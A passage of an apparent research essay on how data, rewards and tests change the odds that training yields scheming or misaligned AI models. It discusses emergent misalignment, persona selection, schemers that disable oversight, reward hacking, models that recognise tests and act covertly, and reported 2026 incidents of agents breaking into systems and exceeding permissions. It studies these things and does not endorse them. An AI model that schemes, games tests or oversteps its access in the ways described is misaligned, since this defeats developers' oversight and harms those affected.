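| Largest error allowed in the multiplier | Share of settings close to 0 | Share of settings close to 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 2% |
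| 0.0001 | 1% | 0.02% |

Changing *w* by 0.1 changes the multiplier by only 0.01 near zero, but by about 0.1 near 1/2. Mathematicians call the solution at zero degenerate because the loss is unusually flat there. This solution initially has five times as much volume as the other, and 50 times as much when we require a closer fit.

In general, the volume in which the loss stays within a small amount *ε* of its minimum shrinks roughly as:

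> volume ∝ *ε*^λ

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and a lower value means more volume. A parameter that affects the loss quadratically near its minimum adds 1/2 to λ, and one that has no effect adds nothing. With squared error, the toy network has λ = 1/4 for the multiplier 0 and λ = 1/2 for the multiplier 1/4. A Bayesian learner weights each parameter setting by how well it fits the data. If two regions fit equally well, then after *n* training examples the learner favours the one with lower λ by a factor of about *n* raised to the difference in λ. Two unneeded parameters lower λ by 1, so with 10,000 examples they give a factor of about 10,000.

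When λ only counts the parameters that matter, it behaves like description length. But it can also favour solutions that take more code. Suppose a network has one parameter that must be close to zero and a second that it doesn't use. If both can range from −1 to 1, and the error is the first parameter's distance from zero, the error stays below 0.01 for 1% of the settings. If the second parameter instead controls a backup, so that the error is the product of both parameters' distances from zero, it stays below 0.01 for 5.6% of the settings. A length prior would penalise the backup for its extra code, while a uniform prior over parameters favours it by more than five to one.

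"Simple" in this theory therefore means something closer to "still works when the parameters are slightly wrong". Language models contain backup components that take over when researchers disable the main ones, but it isn't known whether training favours error correction for this reason. Under this theory, we can't infer the volume of parameter space that schemers occupy from the number of bits in their goals, because a schemer with a short goal might depend on delicate reasoning that small parameter changes would break, or it might be very robust.

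### Solutions that training can't reach

Singular learning theory describes a learner that weighs all parameter settings at once. Gradient descent uses only the slope at its current position, which makes some simple solutions very hard to reach. Suppose a task has 100 yes-or-no inputs, and the answer is whether an odd number of a particular 50 are "yes". A short program can compute this, and ordinary algebra can identify the 50 inputs from little more than 100 examples. But a network that tracks 49 of the right inputs and misses one gets exactly half the answers right, which is no better than guessing. Because being nearly right doesn't improve the score, there is almost no slope to follow. A small network can do the calculation, so by Madhow and Wang's theorem a randomly drawn network that fits enough examples would get it right, but gradient descent from a random start will usually fail.

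Pope had this kind of difference in mind when he cited a paper by Carlo Baldassi and colleagues against the picture of training as random sampling. They suggest that training ends up in broad, connected regions of good solutions. A random draw would usually end up there too if those regions contain most of the volume that fits the data. If they contain only a small part of it, the optimiser reaches them more often than random sampling would, as in Peleg and Hein's experiment. Baldassi and colleagues used a simplified model, so their work doesn't settle which case describes large networks.

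### From digits to goals

Like the addition experiments, these results rule out a uniform prior over functions as a description of training. They are also evidence of a bias toward functions that are simple in some sense, and part of that bias is present before training starts. How much the optimiser adds varies with the task and the network. It added almost nothing in Mingard and colleagues' experiment with digits, but it removed most of the mistakes with 16 training images, and it is the only reason very wide networks that fill in tables do better than chance.

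Estimating the odds of scheming from these results is much harder. Mingard and colleagues count two networks as the same function if they give the same answers on 100 test images. By that standard, a schemer that behaves perfectly in every test would count as the same function as an honest model. To separate them, researchers would have to include situations where the two behave differently, and there are no such situations for a network that sorts odd digits from even ones. Its parameters don't represent long-term goals or an understanding of its own training, so researchers can't use its parameter space to measure which goals take up more volume.

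The studies of random draws also condition on a network that gets every training example right, whereas language models learn from trillions of words that they never predict perfectly. One could condition on a low loss instead, but the results about perfect fits might not carry over.

How much the optimiser matters for scheming also depends on how close the odds are. The two methods usually agreed on the common patterns to within a factor of ten, or a little over 3 bits. A correction of that size would not matter against a gap of 10,000 bits, the larger of Hubinger's two figures, but it could change which kind of model training usually produces if the odds were within a few bits of even.

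## How data, rewards and tests shift what developers get

The networks in those experiments started from random parameters and learned one small task. Companies that build AI assistants start from random parameters only in the first stage, pretraining. In that stage, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of mostly human writing. The company then fine-tunes the network on examples of good answers, trains it further with rewards, tests it, and decides whether to release it. Each stage after pretraining starts with what the previous stage produced.

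Each stage multiplies the odds of getting a sound model. Suppose that after pretraining, a sound model and a harmful one are equally likely to result. If fine-tuning favours sound models by a factor of 18, the odds become 18 to 1. If harmful shortcuts earn more reward, reward training might halve the odds to 9 to 1. Tests that remove nine in ten harmful models then raise them to 90 to 1. If pretraining had left the odds at 10 to 1 against a sound model, the same later stages would have brought them to 9 to 1 in favour.

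These figures are invented, and a real stage may not multiply the odds by a fixed factor. For each stage, we need to know how far it moves the odds and whether it leaves a bias the developer didn't choose.

### Human text and human motives

Pope claims that data shapes an AI's mind more than its architecture does. One reason to believe this is that the code that trains a network may fit in a few thousand lines, while the training text runs to trillions of words, so most of the detail in the trained network has to come from the text. If Pope is right, two companies that train different architectures on the same text should get similar models, and both should resemble people more than a random mind would.

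The usual reply, as in Bensinger's remark about modelling clouds, is that a network can imitate human text without acquiring human motives. A novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone. The network also has to predict people with many different motives, such as con artists and nurses, so even if it picks up human motives, we still need to know which of them will govern its behaviour as an assistant.

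### Text about AIs

If data matters as much as Pope thinks, changing only the data should change how a model behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, varying only the text about AIs. One version learned from an ordinary mix of web text, and another from the same mix with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from the ordinary mix plus artificial documents about AIs facing high-stakes decisions, which made up about 1% of the total. The AIs behaved well in one set of documents and badly in the other.

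The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The bad action in each scenario would help an AI pursue almost any goal of its own, for instance by letting it avoid shutdown or gain resources.

| Text about AIs in pretraining | Bad choices, scenarios like those in the documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
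|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

With the same architecture and training method, adding about 1% more text cut the odds of a bad choice by a factor of eight. The last column shows that the model hadn't just memorised the right answers, because the researchers wrote no documents for those scenarios.

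Tice and colleagues then put all four models through the same fine-tuning and preference training, which makes the better of two answers more likely. When the prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on the ordinary mix still made bad choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining data included text about well-behaved AIs. The effect of pretraining had shrunk, but the odds of a bad choice still differed by a factor of about five.

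The later training didn't quite multiply both models' odds by the same factor. If it had, the better model would have ended at about 6%. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs fits this pattern even less well, since it started as the worst of the four but ended up better than the one trained on the ordinary mix. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

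The researchers trained each version only once, so we can't tell how much the results would vary between runs. The experiment therefore provides evidence about four models' output distributions, but only a little about the induced distribution. The models were also too small to carry out complicated plans, so the questions measured which action they chose, not what they would do with real tools.

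A schemer would also choose the good option in a quiz, and stories about well-behaved AIs may not help a model distinguish honest characters from patient schemers. Longer stories help a little, because schemers have more opportunities to give themselves away. If they did so at 1% of their opportunities, only about 5% would remain hidden after 300. But a schemer that waits until it is certain to succeed could remain hidden throughout.

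### Choosing a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why stories about other AIs would change how a model behaves. It suggests that a network has to model the people in a text to predict what comes next. For example, a network can better continue a story about two rivals for a job if it represents what each of them wants. Pretraining therefore gives the network many characters, or personas. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

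In the strictest version of this idea, fine-tuning works like conditioning. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is, and characters likely to give the answer in the example become more probable.

To see how quickly this could happen, suppose a pretrained model gives a careful Assistant a probability of 98%, and a careless one and a malicious one 1% each. When a user asks for ordinary code, the careful one writes something insecure 1% of the time, the careless one 20% and the malicious one 50%. Fine-tuning on insecure answers then changes the probabilities as follows:

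| Insecure answers in training | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| One | 58% | 12% | 30% |
| Two | 3% | 13% | 83% |

If the user had *asked* for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about security, all three characters might have written it, so the answer would not be evidence of malice and the probabilities would stay the same. Developers can use this by changing training prompts to request the bad behaviour, a technique called inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues report that a model trained on the same insecure code with such prompts does not become broadly misaligned.

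In one experiment, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about its "secret goal". The model then wrote that its goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI risk. Nothing in its later training seems likely to have encouraged this, so the goal probably came from text it was trained on earlier.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless task and a request to help poison a city's water. It gave a probability of 88% to the result that led to the harmless task and 1% to the other, whereas the pretrained version of the model typically gave each about 50%. Later training had therefore changed the model's predictions even for text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle how much of a model's behaviour comes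 from the Assistant.

It is uncertain whether all of a model's goals belong to characters learned from text, and this matters for the dispute over human motives. If they do, we can ask which characters training makes likely. But the network might have goals of its own and play the Assistant only because that serves them. Good behaviour by the Assistant would then be weak evidence of what the network would do in a very different situation.

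Marks and colleagues argue for the first possibility on the grounds that adapting a character the network already has should be easier than building a new source of goals. But networks have learned chess and Go from random parameters through rewards alone, so goal-directed behaviour can develop without human characters. The researchers think that much more reward training could make their account less accurate, although they didn't notice this in 2025.

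Persona selection is a hypothesis about how training data affects which character a model adopts. If it is correct, pretraining provides both the possible characters and their starting probabilities, and developers can unintentionally make a bad character more likely.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues discovered the best-known example of this when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes called for humans to be wiped out. They named this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the misalignment didn't appear when they trained on secure code, or on insecure code that they presented as educational.

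Researchers at OpenAI found that many other kinds of bad answers have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. One model trained to give bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct answers to the same questions didn't have this effect.

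Wang and colleagues also trained a model by rewarding bad advice. A reward is one number per answer, so it contains much less information than a written example. The model still became broadly misaligned. They infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. A malicious character could take many bits to describe from scratch but only a few to select once the network has learned it.

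They found evidence of such a representation inside GPT-4o. One pattern of internal activity, which they called a toxic persona, was stronger in the misaligned models. Adding it to the ordinary model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed those answers.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of similar patterns in four other models. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the patterns, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did.

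Vetter and colleagues conclude that the form of the answers or their machine-written style must matter, as well as their subject. One explanation that fits the persona account is that answers given in the Assistant's place are evidence about the Assistant, rather than about some other character such as the villain of a story.

### Why the general lesson is easier

The insecure examples are consistent with at least two lessons. A model could learn to write bad code and otherwise behave as before, or it could learn to be malicious in general. Fit to the training data therefore can't explain why models often learn the second.

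Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that general misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe that comparison in terms of efficiency and stability. Roughly, an efficient solution fits the training data with a small change to the parameters, and a stable one keeps working when the parameters change slightly. In singular learning theory, solutions that tolerate such changes also take up more volume in parameter space.

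Zhang and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice and varied how the step size changed during training, hoping that some runs would fit the advice equally well but behave better elsewhere. None clearly did. They tried this with only one model and one dataset, so there may be a better-behaved solution that they didn't find.

Of these experiments, the ones on emergent misalignment provide the strongest evidence of a bias that data did not remove. The examples showed bad answers in one subject, and after training the models gave bad answers in others too. At least part of this bias in fine-tuning comes from earlier data, because the models had already been trained on text about malicious people and trained to act as assistants. A network trained only on code would have no malicious character for fine-tuning to select. The bias therefore doesn't come from the space of all programs,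 or only from the parameter-function map of a network with random parameters.

More data can also counteract emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a similar recovery depended largely on the length of the answers. When the good and bad examples had similar lengths, the models could still switch between good and bad behaviour. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, pretraining on text about well-behaved AIs did not prevent emergent misalignment.

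The effect also varies widely between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on unrelated subjects, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). Models' average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Fine-tuning on good answers to the same questions had almost no effect.

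Some of this variation may come from how the experiment was run. The fine-tuning method changed only some of the parameters, and it may have affected Qwen3.8-27B less because of that model's unusual architecture. Ministral-3-14B lost some of its general ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once. Even so, we can't tell how much a dataset will change the odds without knowing the starting model.

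Many fine-tuned models had the same overall rate of misalignment on the usual test questions but differed in how often they deceived users or discriminated against people. Training could make one kind of harm less likely and another more likely. Multiplying one set of odds through the stages, as in the example at the start, leaves out these differences.

### A coin in the wrong place

In an older example, a small amount of varied data largely removed an unwanted bias. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always on the right, and it learned to run to the right. When they moved the coin in about 2% of the training levels, the agent learned to go for the coin much more reliably.

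A small share can be enough because training lasts a long time. If training includes 10,000 levels, 2% is 200 levels in which running right misses the coin. An agent that goes for the coin earns more reward on those levels, so training can favor going for the coin over running right.

Many strange rules would still fit all 10,000 levels, such as going for the coin except when the walls are a colour the agent has never seen. Moving the coins couldn't exclude such rules, so the agent's success also depended on an inductive bias that favoured the intended rule. This counts against the idea that an agent will probably learn the wrong goal just because most goals that fit its training are wrong.

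The remedy worked because the researchers knew which two rules to separate and could create levels where the rules led to different behaviour. Fine-tuning only on insecure code gives a model no examples that separate rules in this way. Developers could add ordinary good answers on other subjects. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites the argument that harmless data should be mixed in because training on narrow data alone is unrealistic.

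### Rewards and motives

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioural selection model describes how rewards affect motives. It treats an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, meaning parts of its thinking that influence what it does. A pattern gains influence if the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it. Three kinds of pattern could do very well:

- A fitness-seeker wants reward, or wants to keep its influence after training.
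- A schemer wants that influence as a means to some other long-term goal.
- A kludge is a mixture of narrower aims that happen to earn reward, such as agreeing with users and making software tests pass.

If cheating on a programming task earns the most reward, all three will cheat when they can. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the original essay, emphasises that they may behave very differently after training. A schemer might try to disable oversight, while a kludge might keep flattering people and passing tests.

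By the selection formula, patterns that earn equal rewards keep the same odds relative to one another. But rewards can still make scheming more likely overall. Suppose that an honest pattern starts with a probability of 90%, a kludge with 7%, a fitness-seeker with 2% and a schemer with 1%. If training favours cheating by a factor of 20, and the honest pattern is the only one that doesn't cheat, the probabilities become:

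| | Honest | Kludge | Fitness-seeker | Schemer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 90% | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| After reward training | 31% | 48% | 14% | 7% |

The schemer is now seven times as likely, although the reward never favoured it over the other two cheats. Seeing the model cheat would let developers rule out the honest pattern, but it wouldn't show them which of the other three is responsible. Correcting the reward so that cheating no longer increases it would remove the advantage of all three.

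The behavioural selection model is a way of reasoning about training, not an experiment, so it doesn't show that data changes what developers are likely to get. It identifies cases in which rewards leave an earlier bias in place. According to the follow-up, the model leaves out how an AI might change its motives by reflecting on them, which could be the main influence. AIs that remember more and communicate with one another might also develop new motives after release.

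### Tests as a filter

Tests remove models without changing the ones that pass. Suppose a process produces 90 sound models and 10 bad ones, and every sound model passes. Before testing, the odds that a model is sound are 9 to 1. If the tests catch 90% of the bad models, only 1 bad model remains and the odds rise to 90 to 1. If the bad models usually recognise the tests and the tests catch only 10% of them, 9 bad models remain and the odds rise only to 10 to 1, so the developer has learned almost nothing from the tests.

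More tests help only if they catch bad models that earlier tests missed. Suppose that out of 1,000 models, 900 are sound, 90 are bad and can be caught by testing, and 10 are bad but always detect a test and pass it. Each round of testing catches 90% of the remaining catchable models and none of the 10.

| Rounds of testing | Clumsy models left | Models left that recognise tests | Odds of a sound model |
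|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 9 to 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 47 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 10 | 83 to 1 |
| Many | 0 | 10 | 90 to 1 |

The odds never exceed 90 to 1, however many rounds there are. If each round had caught 90% of all the remaining bad models, two rounds would have raised the odds to 900 to 1.

The outcome also depends on what developers do with a model that fails. If they discard it and start from scratch, they are drawing from the same distribution until a model passes, and the odds are those in the table. If they keep training the model until it passes, the test becomes part of the reward, which may correct the problem or may teach the model to hide it. Developers need to keep some tests separate from training to find out which has happened.

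Models' ability to recognise tests is a practical problem. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained the o3 model to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. The share of tests in which it acted covertly fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model thinks the situation is real.

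A low rate of covert action in tests could be misleading. For example, a hypothetical model might act covertly 5% of the time when it thinks the situation is real and 0.1% of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognised 90% of tests, the measured rate would be about 0.6%, roughly an eighth of the rate in real use.

### Unauthorised actions in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be doing a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August by METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

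In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

These cases show that real development processes give harmful conduct more than negligible probability, but they don't let us estimate that probability precisely. The 1,200 agents did not come from 1,200 separate training processes, and they were in contact with one another, so their decisions weren't independent. The share that joined in is some evidence about the output distribution in one unusual situation, but much weaker evidence about how often a developer's process would produce models that behave this way.

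The cases also don't establish that the space of programs caused the incidents. We would expect incidents like these if almost every program capable of such work were harmful, but also if harmless programs were common and training had favoured agents that pursue a high score by any available means. To tell these explanations apart, we could change the data or rewards and see whether equally capable agents still misbehave on the same tasks. Tice and colleagues made this kind of comparison with small models and found that changing the data made a large difference.

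The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that tests can lead a developer to withhold a model. If developers discard many bad models, anyone who estimates the induced distribution from released models alone will underestimate how often training produces bad ones.
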